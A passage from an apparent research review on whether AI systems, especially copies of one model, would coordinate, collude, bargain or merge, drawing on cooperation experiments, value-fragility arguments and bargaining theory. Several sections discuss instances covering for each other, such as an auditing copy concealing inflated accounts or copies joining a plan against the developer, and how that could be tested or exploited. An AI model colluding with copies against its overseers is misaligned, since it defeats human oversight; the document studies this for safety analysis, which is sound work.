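With the first wording, selfish players became more generous when told they were playing against themselves, and collective-minded players became less generous. Long and Teplica suggest that the collective-minded players may have become wary of defection. In these games, the models also explained their reasoning and were reminded of the opponent's name before every round. Most of the effect disappeared in games that used the second wording and left out the explanations and reminders.

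In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together with the same instructions. When told to prioritise collective welfare, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more per round if it knew the others were copies, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 also contributed more, but Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Knowing that it faces copies can therefore raise or lower a model's cooperation, depending on the model and its instructions. All these games had many rounds, so players could respond to earlier contributions as well as to their partners' identity.

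Actual similarity has a more consistent effect. Affonso found that most models cooperated with themselves at least as much as with other models. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared how different models represent text internally and found that the similarity of these representations predicted cooperation better than four other factors did, including whether the models came from the same family. These are correlations, so they don't show that the models cooperated because they recognised each other as similar.

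### Options that stand out

Coordination is easier when nobody gains by defecting and the parties only need to make the same choice. Suppose two people who cannot communicate will each win a prize if they name the same whole number from 1 to 100. They will often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices, now known as focal points, which stand out to everyone and which everyone expects to stand out to the others.

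The same options could stand out to similarly trained models because they learn which answers are common from much of the same text. Two copies of a model may therefore give the same answer even if neither reasons about the other. If a model asked to name a city answers Paris 80% of the time, and London and Tokyo 10% each, two copies answering independently will agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 66% of the time.

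In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated this kind of matching from deliberate coordination. They asked 301 people and 16 models to name things such as a city, a colour or a month. In one version of the task, players could give any valid answer. In another they were rewarded for giving the same answer as their partner, and in a third for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

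| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a model matched more than twice as often as people when both were trying to match, but most of that advantage existed even when they weren't trying. The reward for matching raised agreement by 14 percentage points for copies and 17 for people. The models did respond to the task, though, as the number 1 rose from 5.8% of their answers when any positive number would do to 78.8% when they had to match.

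The same similarity was a disadvantage when the task rewarded different answers. Gemma 3 still gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time, even though models could list many valid answers. AI systems that needed to divide up targets or hiding places without communicating might therefore do worse than people.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and fell by 2 points in the task that rewarded different answers. Copies seem to coordinate mainly because they have the same habits, not because they have been told they are copies.

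In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had given to groups of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. For each question, a player simply picked an option, guessed what a partner would pick, or tried to match a partner's choice. To score a group, they multiplied the chance that two of its members chose the same option by the number of options. A group that chooses randomly scores about 1, and a group whose members all choose the same one of five options scores 5.

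A mixed group of seven Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models coordinated about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. When asked to choose between several prizes, people in Nottingham overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given a list of years, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people tended to choose 2000.

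Aharon and colleagues found that models coordinated substantially better with others from the same family. When trying to match, the Llama models scored 2.24 on the Amsterdam questions and the Qwen models 1.92, compared with 1.85 for people. On the Nottingham questions, Llama scored 2.50, Qwen 2.14 and people 2.18. The researchers write that people stayed ahead in Nottingham even when the models came from one family, but the Llama models scored higher than people there.

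Focal points can also work when players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table game, two players separately decide which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of it. An obvious solution is to give each disc to the nearer player, and GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that followed this rule. When researchers paired its choices with those people had made in an earlier experiment, the two sides earned a combined total of about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. A focal point can therefore help an AI system coordinate with people too, if both notice it.

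### What could break the match

Near copies may not be similar enough for the argument to work, even if they usually make the same choice. Suppose A and B each defect 95% of the time, independently of each other. They will make the same choice 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the time, well above the threshold of 71%. But if A cooperates, B still has only a 5% chance of cooperating. A therefore needs to know how likely B is to cooperate if A does, and how likely if A doesn't, and it can't work this out from their past rate of agreement alone.

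Even identical copies can make different choices, because most models generate their words partly at random. If two copies each independently cooperate 70% of the time, they will make the same choice in only 58% of games. Ballestero and colleagues found that increasing the randomness of copies' answers made them agree less. An agent might still reason that its choice is evidence about the policy it shares with its copy, but one game is weak evidence about a policy it already knows well.

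Different prompts are a more serious problem in practice. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are rarely exact copies, because that requires the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. When Ballestero and colleagues assigned models different human characters to play, the models matched less often. Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B sometimes reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list. Two copies with this habit will choose differently if they see the options in different orders, even though they follow the same rule.

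In many real situations, instances of the same system would face different decisions. If one instance prepares a firm's accounts and another audits them, the first decides whether to inflate the figures and the second decides whether to report it. They can't coordinate just by expecting each other to do the same thing. Each would have to reason about a more general policy, such as "cover for copies", and expect the other to think of that policy and apply it in the same way. The experiments with names, numbers and simple games do not test this.

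Coordination is harder in large groups. Suppose a plan fails unless all 100 instances join, and if one joins, each of the others independently has a 95% chance of joining too. The chance that they all join is then 0.95<sup>99</sup>, or about 0.6%. Copies' choices are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance could be much higher. But even three-player games made cooperation much harder for the models that Kundu and colleagues tested.

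Copies can also match by defecting. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, so two copies of it would both defect and get a worse outcome than if both had cooperated. If "cooperating" means joining a plan against the developer, this kind of matching protects people. An instance that decides to report the plan has evidence that its copies will report it too, which makes joining look riskier.

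Developers can use the same similarity to predict what copies will do. They have the weights, so they can run another instance in the same situation and see which option it chooses. They could also falsely tell an instance that a copy is waiting for it to join a plan, just as an overseer might pose as another AI system in an email. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could manipulate AI agents with false claims about similarity, and the models acted on random scores, which suggests that this would often work. A more careful model might require proof that its partner was really a copy. This would make the model harder to deceive, but real copies would also find it harder to coordinate.

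## How extreme optimisation magnifies small differences in goals

Systems trained in similar ways may end up with goals that are close but not identical. Under Premise 3, this similarity is enough for easy coordination, but it may not be if value fragility is true. The objection applies mainly to fine-tuned variants, successive generations and models from different developers, since copies with a shared goal have no difference to magnify.

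### From human values to any two agents

The idea began as a claim about human values in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited those values reliably and in detail. Yudkowsky described three minds that each have nearly all human values but lack one part of them. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not what they were about, might feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

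Yudkowsky thought that several omissions would be fatal, but not all of them. Elsewhere he compared a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the right person. He also doubted that intelligence would supply the missing values. An efficient mind explores for as long as exploring is useful and then keeps using the best option it has found, so it doesn't need the human taste for novelty.

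The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out that the usual argument for this view doesn't limit which differences it covers. In August 2024 he defined value fragility for any two agents as the claim that, if their values differ slightly, a future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will by default be quite low in value by the other's. The loss is mutual if each agent's values differ slightly from the other's in the same sense. People would dislike a universe of paperclips, and an AI system that wanted paperclips would dislike a universe of flourishing people. The loss can also be one-sided. An agent that wants at least one paperclip is perfectly happy with the ideal world of an agent that wants as many as possible, but the second agent may be unhappy with the first's ideal world.

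Carlsmith's definition concerns values on reflection, the consistent values an agent would endorse after thinking them through. It is a separate claim that agents with slightly different minds would still have different values after reflecting. If reflection leads from many starting points to the same values, small differences between AI systems might disappear before any of them optimises hard. But if reflection preserves or widens the differences, and value fragility is also true, even agents that began almost alike would place little value on each other's ideal futures.

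Yudkowsky expects goals to diverge because failed predictions can expose a false belief, but an agent can pursue any of a great many consistent goals without such a failure. Carlsmith's best guess is that slightly different versions of one person would often reach the same values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that a narrow target is not always hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aim for those few. This makes convergence more likely if both agents are trying to find the same correct values, but two AI systems that each refine their own goal have no common target. Variants of one model may still reflect in similar ways because they reason similarly. The experiments on models' preferences provide little evidence about this because they record answers to short questions.

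### Why hard search finds the disagreements

The argument for value fragility draws on Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people rely on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In one of them, extremal Goodhart, two measures give similar scores to ordinary options but different scores to the extreme options that an intensive search finds.

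Karnofsky's example is a shopping assistant that seeks the highest customer satisfaction score. If it chooses among ten televisions, the one that would score highest is probably a good purchase. But if it can choose among all the messages it could send, the highest score may come from one that flatters the customer into giving full marks.

The same thing can happen between two AI systems. Suppose A's goal is to make some quantity x as large as possible, while x is worth x − x²/1,000 to B. As long as x cannot exceed 100, both systems will choose 100, which is worth 90 to B. If new technology lets x reach 1,000, A will choose 1,000, which is worth nothing to B, while B would have chosen 500, which is worth 250 to it. If x can reach 10,000, A's choice is worth −90,000 to B. Neither goal has changed, and an observer who had only seen the two systems choose values up to 100 would have concluded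 that their goals were the same.

Carlsmith suggests that over a large enough set of options, two goals might stop being correlated, so that the best outcome for one would be no better for the other than a random outcome. Most agents would get very little from a random arrangement of matter. An agent that mainly wants to prevent something, such as suffering, might not mind, because most arrangements contain none. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it still has to be explained when and why the correlation breaks down.

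One reader of Carlsmith's later essay showed that pursuing one goal to the extreme cannot lead to a much worse outcome by the standards of another if the two goals are close everywhere. Suppose A and B never disagree by more than 1 point about what an outcome is worth. A's favourite outcome is worth at most 1 point less to B than to A, and B's favourite is worth at most 1 point more to B than to A. Since A values its own favourite at least as much as B's, B loses at most 2 points if A gets its way. B can lose more only if the two goals differ by more than 1 point on some outcome, though they may still agree on every outcome that anyone has tested.

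Large differences between goals may not be disastrous either. Suppose A's goal is B's goal plus an unrelated error, and A searches a huge number of options for the one that scores highest on its own goal. If very large errors are more common than outcomes that are very good by B's goal, A will mostly find options that score highly because of the error. If the very good outcomes are more common, A will mostly find options that B likes too.

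### Different weights and missing ingredients

How much B loses depends heavily on how its goal differs from A's. Suppose the agents have one unit of resources to divide between two goods, x and y. A values 0.51x + 0.49y and B values 0.49x + 0.51y. A's best outcome puts everything into x, which is worth 0.49 to B. B's best outcome puts everything into y, which is worth 0.51 to B, so A's choice gives B 0.49 ÷ 0.51, or about 96% of its maximum. A gets the same share from B's best outcome. The small difference in goals therefore causes only a small loss, even though each agent optimises as hard as possible and puts nothing into one of the goods.

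Now suppose there are three goods, with x + y + z = 1. A values x·y and B values x·y·z, so their goals differ only in z. A's best outcome divides everything equally between x and y and leaves nothing for z, so B gets zero. B's best outcome has a third of each good, which gives A 1/9, or 44% of its maximum of 1/4.

The loss comes from leaving z out almost entirely, not from giving it slightly too little weight. Suppose A values x·y·z<sup>w</sup>, where w is the weight A gives z relative to the weight B gives it.

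| Weight A gives z (w) | Resources A puts into z | What B gets, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A undervalues z by a tenth, B hardly loses anything. If A undervalues it a hundredfold, B loses nearly everything.

Adding aims to a goal may also do less harm than leaving one out. *On the fragility of values* argues that an agent maximising the sum of a fully defined goal and another goal will usually still produce a world that is good by the first. In the example, this depends on the relative scale of the two goals. If A maximised x·y + x·y·z, it would still put nothing into z, because x·y can reach much higher values than x·y·z. If A first rescaled both goals so that each had a maximum of 1, it would put 23% of the resources into z, and B would get 93% of its maximum.

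The second example multiplies the goods together, so plenty of one can't make up for having none of another. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) suggests that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Its toy model has five factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that beats three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and even one that beats 99.9% of them scores only about 0.48. Nearly all the value is in the rare futures that do well on every factor.

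Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that Yudkowsky's examples show what happens when a component of value is missing entirely, and that this implies little about smaller errors. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces from many examples almost never leave out the nose. Someone who tried to write down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned them from a vast number of examples would be more likely to get everything roughly right.

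This is a good reason to expect fewer missing ingredients, but training could still miss one that never varied. If z was always the same in the training examples, an agent that valued x·y would have ranked every option the same way as one that valued x·y·z. Two AI systems with the same training data would probably miss the same ingredient. That shared omission would give them nothing to fight over, but both would be dangerous to anyone who cared about z. Fragility caused by gaps in the data is therefore a bigger problem between AI systems and people than between AI systems trained alike.

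### Valuing the means as well as the end

A small error in a goal can also do great harm when the goal includes everything that matters. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between three states. It waits in a common state, where it earns nothing, until it reaches a halfway state, where it loses 1 point. From there it can move to a goal state, where it earns a large reward before returning to the common state. It can also stay in the halfway state indefinitely.

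Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. A second agent has the same goal, except that it has come to value the halfway state for its own sake, giving it 5 points instead of −1. It would earn about 1.03 points per step by completing rounds but earns 5 per step by staying halfway, so it never moves on. By the first agent's standards, staying there scores −1 per step, the worst possible result.

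Marklund and colleagues prove that any such confusion of means with ends, however slight, leads to the worst result if the reward is large enough and the wait long enough. The 6-point change in the example is small compared with the reward of 100, but large compared with the first agent's average, which can never exceed 0.97 points per step. By that second standard the two goals are far apart, so the result is consistent with the limit on what B can lose when goals are close everywhere.

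Training could easily cause a system to treat a means as an end. People often choose things for what they lead to. They may eat vegetables to stay healthy, for example, but common methods of learning from human choices may treat eating vegetables as the goal. Two developers using the same method might still produce systems that overvalue different means, depending on which choices their data recorded. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a state that leads to them is easy to stay in.

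### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete goal is bound to do harm. They consider a human who gives a robot a goal that leaves out some of what the human cares about. The mathematics applies equally to any agent B that has to live with the results of what another agent, A, optimises. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and the model makes these assumptions:

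- B's utility changes continuously and rises with every attribute. A's utility does the same for the attributes in its goal.
- A's goal leaves out at least one attribute that B values, and it never changes.
- Resources are limited. Each state has a cost, which also changes continuously and rises with every attribute, and A can reach only the states it can afford.
- Every attribute has a lowest possible value.
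- A keeps improving the world by its own goal until it reaches or approaches the highest utility available to it.

The first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute that A's goal leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state. This is because if an omitted attribute were any higher, A could reduce it slightly without doing worse by its own goal, and use the freed resources to improve an attribute it does value. The state therefore could not have been the best one for A.

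For B, this may be only a modest loss, but the second theorem shows that it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. The first, called compactness, is roughly that moving far enough from the present state in any direction makes the world either unachievable with the available resources or very bad for B. This holds, for example, if extra amounts of each attribute are worth less and less to B relative to the resources they require, and a few technical conditions are met. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Then, for any chosen level of utility, A's optimisation will eventually push B to that level or below it. Without compactness, this is not guaranteed, because there is some incomplete goal that A could pursue without pushing B that low.

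Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the designer's best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The system optimises only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, the designer's total rose at first and then fell below where it had started, and the same happened with every other pair of attributes. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, which gives the designer a total of 14.1, or 71% of the maximum.

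That figure shows how much the outcome depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Neth makes this point in *Against Proxy Optimization* as one of two criticisms of the second theorem. If the omitted attributes have a lower limit, B might even end up better off than it began. The other criticism is that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although an incomplete goal can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

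Neth offers a simpler condition. Suppose B now has more than the minimum of some omitted attribute, and every possible state with the minimum of it would be worse for B than the present one. If A's optimisation settles on a final state, B will then be worse off than it is today. The x·y·z example meets this condition whenever B starts with some of all three goods. B's utility can't fall below zero in that example, so A can't make things arbitrarily bad, but it does reduce B's utility to zero.

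These results describe the long run and do not show how soon the harm begins. They also assume that nobody interferes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that B can gain if A has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged or, under further conditions, if B can keep revising A's goal as the world changes. A developer might have that power over an AI system, but another AI system might not.

### Whether real systems would meet the conditions

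Carlsmith doubts that value fragility applies to every powerful agent. Perhaps the most important question is how hard real AI systems will optimise. The usual argument assumes that a capable system maximises a single consistent measure of value, which he considers a substantial claim that needs its own evidence. He also thinks the standard example of an AI system that wants paperclips makes fragility look more obvious than it is. If a system tries to be helpful, honest and harmless but slightly misunderstands what these mean, it is much less clear how hard it would have to optimise before it acted very differently from a system that understood them correctly.

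Grace describes systems that pursue goals without maximising anything. An AI system that worked to make a supermarket chain profitable might plan and negotiate as a good manager would, without considering manipulating everyone's brain to raise profits. Buyers have reason to prefer such systems if maximisers tend to have harmful side effects, though they also want systems that find good strategies without being told. Many goals are also short-term. A system that only wants to win its current chess game has no reason to acquire resources. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts that even minor flaws could matter in a system that optimised extremely hard for long-term outcomes, but argues that developers don't need to build such systems.

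Current models seem to be far from this kind of optimiser. Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes the models had ranked highly than for outcomes they had ranked low. Later systems that run companies or research programmes for years may be different, since their owners will reward them for finding options that nobody else has thought of.

A second condition is that the value each agent gets keeps growing in proportion to the resources it controls. Such an agent does best by finding the most valuable way to use a unit of matter and energy and repeating it everywhere. Suppose A and B have slightly different ideas of happiness, and B thinks A's favourite arrangement is worth a thousandth as much as its own. A universe full of A's arrangement then gives B 0.1% of the value it could have had. Dividing the universe among many such agents doesn't help B if none of them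 shares its idea of happiness.

The outcome can be very different if B is easier to satisfy and A cares about B even slightly. Suppose A maximises the share of resources it keeps plus 0.05 times B's satisfaction. If B's satisfaction equals the share it receives, A gives B nothing, because each unit given away lowers A's total by 1 and raises it by only 0.05. Suppose instead that B's satisfaction is s ÷ (s + 0.001), where s is its share, so that 0.1% of the resources is enough to half satisfy it. A then does best by giving B about 0.6%, which brings B to 86% of its maximum satisfaction. If A did not care about B at all, it would still give B nothing, however easy B was to satisfy.

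Forethought warns that an agent can be hard to please even if there is a limit on how much value is possible. In one natural model, an agent that counts good and bad things separately, with a limit on each, can lose more than half of the possible value if one unit of resources in 10<sup>22</sup> goes to something bad.

Value fragility also assumes that agents care only about outcomes. Many people refuse to lie or steal even when it would get them a result they want, and an AI system might have similar rules. If A would never take what belongs to B, it would leave B's supply of z alone, much like the robot that cannot change the omitted attributes. B would then have less to fear from A's power, even if the two agents still wanted very different futures.

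### The same argument among people

If small differences in values are enough to make a future worthless, people should fear each other's ideal futures too. Carlsmith writes that some of his friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience for ever, or with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality. Yudkowsky considered both kinds of future almost worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on most everyday questions, but with unlimited power classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

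People have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, and their values may converge when they reflect. But anyone who relies on this has to explain why the same would not be true of AI systems that learned from human writing. Grace argues that human values already cover a range of possibilities, so a future shaped by an AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse on average than one shaped by some other person. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay added that if every new agent with different values made things worse, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems wrong.

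The comparison with people also affects premise 4. If any difference in goals makes a future worthless, an AI system has no more reason to want a similar system to win than to want humans to win. If only some differences do, the more similar system is not always the better choice. Suppose people value the product of five goods, x·y·z·u·v, while A values only x·y and B values only x·y·z. The people's best outcome splits resources equally among all five goods, so it has some value to B. A's best outcome contains no z, so it is worthless to B, even though B's goals are closer to A's than to the people's.

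| Whose best outcome happens | A gets | B gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| B's | 44% | 100% | 0 |
| The people's | 16% | 22% | 100% |

A would rather have B win than have people win. B would rather have people win than have A win, even though B's goal differs from A's by one ingredient and from people's by two. If people didn't care about z, B would get nothing whether people or A won.

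## Whether AI systems with different goals would fight or bargain

If value fragility is true, two AI systems with slightly different goals might each place almost no value on a future the other controlled. That would give them a strong reason to compete, but they wouldn't necessarily fight, because fighting destroys things they both want.

### Why a deal can beat fighting

Wars between countries raise the same puzzle. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that because war destroys lives and resources, there should usually be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to it. Anyone who expects rational enemies to fight has to explain what stops them from reaching such a settlement.

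Suppose AI systems A and B both claim the same 100 units of resources. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 units and leave the winner with the other 80. If each system cares only about the resources it controls, war is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 units to each. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each more than 40 units.

Now suppose each system values the other's holdings at half its own. The 80 units left after a war are worth 80 to the winner and 40 to the loser, so war is worth 60 on average. A split that gives A x units is worth x + 0.5 × (100 − x) = 50 + 0.5x to A, so A prefers it to war when x is above 20. The same holds for B's share, so the range of splits that both prefer to war widens to those giving A between 20 and 80 units.

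More generally, if each system values a unit the other holds at s times a unit of its own, the smallest share worth accepting is (40 − 60s) ÷ (1 − s).

| Value of the other's holdings (s) | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 to 80 |
| 0.25 | 33 to 67 |
| 0 | 40 to 60 |
| −0.5 | 47 to 53 |
| −1 | None |

Value fragility implies an s close to 0, which leaves less room for a deal but still some. A deal becomes impossible only when s reaches −1, where each system dislikes the other's gains as much as it values its own. A system that wants paperclips, by contrast, objects to pencils only because they use up resources.

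One essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser must be mortal enemies, because only one of them can fill the universe with its product. A reader replied that a maker of red paperclips and a maker of blue ones could settle on 70% red and 30% blue. The reader's argument is stronger, because a maximiser tries to make as many paperclips as it can, and a deal that guarantees 50 units of steel will yield more of them on average than a fight with an even chance of winning 80.

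Some prizes are hard to divide, such as control of a single weapon. The two sides could draw lots for such a prize, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But this works only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.9, and the two agree to roll a ten-sided die instead, with A losing on one number. If A can attack anyway after a bad roll, its chance of getting the prize is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and B has gained nothing from the agreement.

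### Why bargaining can fail

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) define costly conflict as an outcome that is worse for everyone involved than another they could have had. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can.) They trace such conflict between rational agents to private information, an inability to make credible commitments, and miscoordination. They also consider agents that want conflict for its own sake, or at least don't find it costly.

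Private information can leave two sides with no split that both would accept. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and a war would leave 80 for the winner and none for the loser. If each has a secret weapon and so puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, each expects 56 units from a war, and no division of the 100 units gives both that much. If each put its chance at 0.6, both would want at least 48, and a deal would still be possible.

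Two AI systems can't always learn each other's strength by talking. A weak system gains by claiming to be strong, so the other has little reason to believe such a claim. A strong system may have to give up its advantage to prove that it has one. For example, if system A knows of a flaw in system B's software that it could exploit, showing B the flaw lets B fix it.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to war between AI systems and people. It predicts that the two sides would disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the weapons would be new. Both reasons also apply to conflict between AI systems. Two instances of one model should find it easier to agree on who would win, since they have the same abilities and tend to draw similar conclusions from the same evidence, although each could still hide how many machines it controls.

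Commitment is hardest when power is shifting. Suppose B will be stronger next year and will then win a war with probability 0.8. War next year would be worth 64 to B, so B will not stick to any deal that gives it less. But A can get 40 by fighting now, and the two amounts add up to 104 when there are only 100 units to divide. B would promise A a share of 45 today to avoid a war, but A has no reason to believe B will keep the promise, so A attacks while it still has an even chance of winning.

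If each values the other's holdings half as much as its own, the same shift in power does not lead to war. A war next year would be worth 72 to B and an equal split 75, so B would keep to the split even after it became stronger. Partly shared goals therefore make promises easier to keep and widen the range of possible deals. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts that AI capabilities will keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps, which would make promises between AI systems and people hard to believe. Between two AI systems, growth causes this problem only if one grows faster than the other.

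Miscoordination can cause a war even when both sides know everything relevant and can make binding commitments. Suppose two AI systems are dividing 100 units. A, which contributed most of the computers, publicly commits to accepting no less than 60, while B commits to an equal split. Each would have accepted the other's demand if it had not committed to its own, but the demands add up to 110 and neither system can now back down.

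Similar systems may have the same idea of a fair split, which would help them reach a deal. But similar reasoning can also cause a clash. If two copies each conclude that the other will settle for 40%, both will demand 60%.

Systems that want to harm each other are a different problem, because better information and firmer promises don't change what the systems want. A developer might create such systems by training models in contests. Rewarding model A for its score minus model B's corresponds to an s of −1, the only value in the table where no possible deal is better than war.

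Clifton and colleagues accept that capable AI systems could avoid some conflicts by revealing private information and making credible commitments. But they warn that early rivalry might make it risky to adopt the technology needed to do this, and that some of the obstacles are computational and may be hard for even very capable systems to overcome.

### Reading each other's code

People usually rely on courts or reputation to enforce agreements. AI systems might need neither if they can inspect each other's code. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) discusses this with Oesterheld, who has studied cooperation based on similarity. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player either cooperates by giving the other $3 or defects by taking $1.

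Now suppose each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other. A simple solution from the 1980s is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets $3. Neither can gain by submitting anything else, because the other program would then defect and leave them with at most $1.

The solution is fragile because it breaks if one program has an extra space or has the same rule written in a different order. A population of such programs would divide into groups of exact copies that cooperated only within their own group.

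Later programs respond to what the other program does, whatever its text looks like. The "ε-grounded Fair Bot" cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. If ε is 0.05, each level has a 5% chance of stopping, so the chain ends after about 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates and every level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate. A player who instead submitted a program that always defected would get $1 plus a 5% chance of $3 more, or $1.15 on average.

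A third type of program cooperates if it can prove from the other's code that the other will cooperate. Oesterheld (2022) showed that these proof-based programs and the ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperate with each other, so players can cooperate without first agreeing on a design.

If advanced AI systems could do the same, they could cooperate even with very different goals. But the result also makes similarity less important than premise 3 suggests. A Fair Bot's cooperation depends on whether it can run or read the other party's code, and it can't do either with a person.

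A trained neural network, however, has no readable code of this kind. One forum commenter compared AI systems reading each other's weights to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. The Fair Bot partly avoids this problem because it only has to run the other program, which it could do with a neural network it didn't understand. But A would need a copy of B's weights and some assurance that B really uses them. B might also behave differently if it could tell it was being simulated, a problem human testers also face. Sharing its weights would also be risky for B, because A could search them for weaknesses to exploit.

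Systems might avoid revealing themselves by writing a short, ordinary program to control whatever they are arguing about. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide donations. A and B could each check such a program line by line before giving it control of the 100 units. The program would bind them only while neither could seize the units by force.

Another drawback of being readable is that it makes threats credible. Suppose A rewrites itself so that it will fight unless it gets 60 units, and proves this to B before B can do the same. B's best option is then to accept the remaining 40. If both try this at once, their commitments conflict and they fight. The tactic works only against a rival that gives in to such commitments, so B could protect itself by becoming a system that A can see will refuse unfair splits.

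Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an advanced system might change its own goal if others can partly observe that goal and adjust how they treat the system. A different goal may help it to cooperate, make promises, threaten others or resist blackmail. For example, a paperclip maximiser that came to value keeping its word could get deals it otherwise could not, and end up with more paperclips. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, but if Miller and colleagues are right, competition would favour some goals over others.

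### Merging goals and building a successor

Two AI systems might also remove the conflict by becoming one system. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one side knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but managers and employees have their own interests, so somebody has to keep supervising them.

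Dai suggested that AI systems could avoid the effort of supervision by building a third system to maximise a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and property. They would need to check the new system only while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving which code an existing system was running, and concluded that a whole society of AI systems might choose to merge into one.

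Systems that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. Dai pointed out that this process could stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

A merged system can do better than a split. Suppose A wants red paperclips and B wants blue ones, but each values a purple paperclip at 0.8 of its favourite. If they equally divide enough steel for 100 paperclips, each gets 50 paperclips' worth of value, whereas making only purple paperclips gives each 80. Value fragility would make such compromises rare. If A and B both considered purple paperclips nearly worthless, the merged system could do no better than divide the steel.

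A weighted average can also give one side nothing. Suppose A and B give their goals equal weight and purple is not an option. If red paperclips take even slightly less steel to make, the merged system will make only red ones. The two could avoid this by fixing the division of steel in advance, or by telling the merged system to maximise the number of red paperclips multiplied by the number of blue. Maximising that product would lead it to use half of the steel for each colour, even if one colour takes more steel per paperclip.

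In a LessWrong discussion, one participant described how two systems that didn't trust each other might build a joint successor. They would agree on a design, build it in a place that both could monitor, and gradually transfer their resources to it before shutting down. If they transferred 1 unit at a time, neither could gain much by cheating at any step. The participant recognised that the final shutdown might be a weak point, since each system would have to be sure that the other had shut down.

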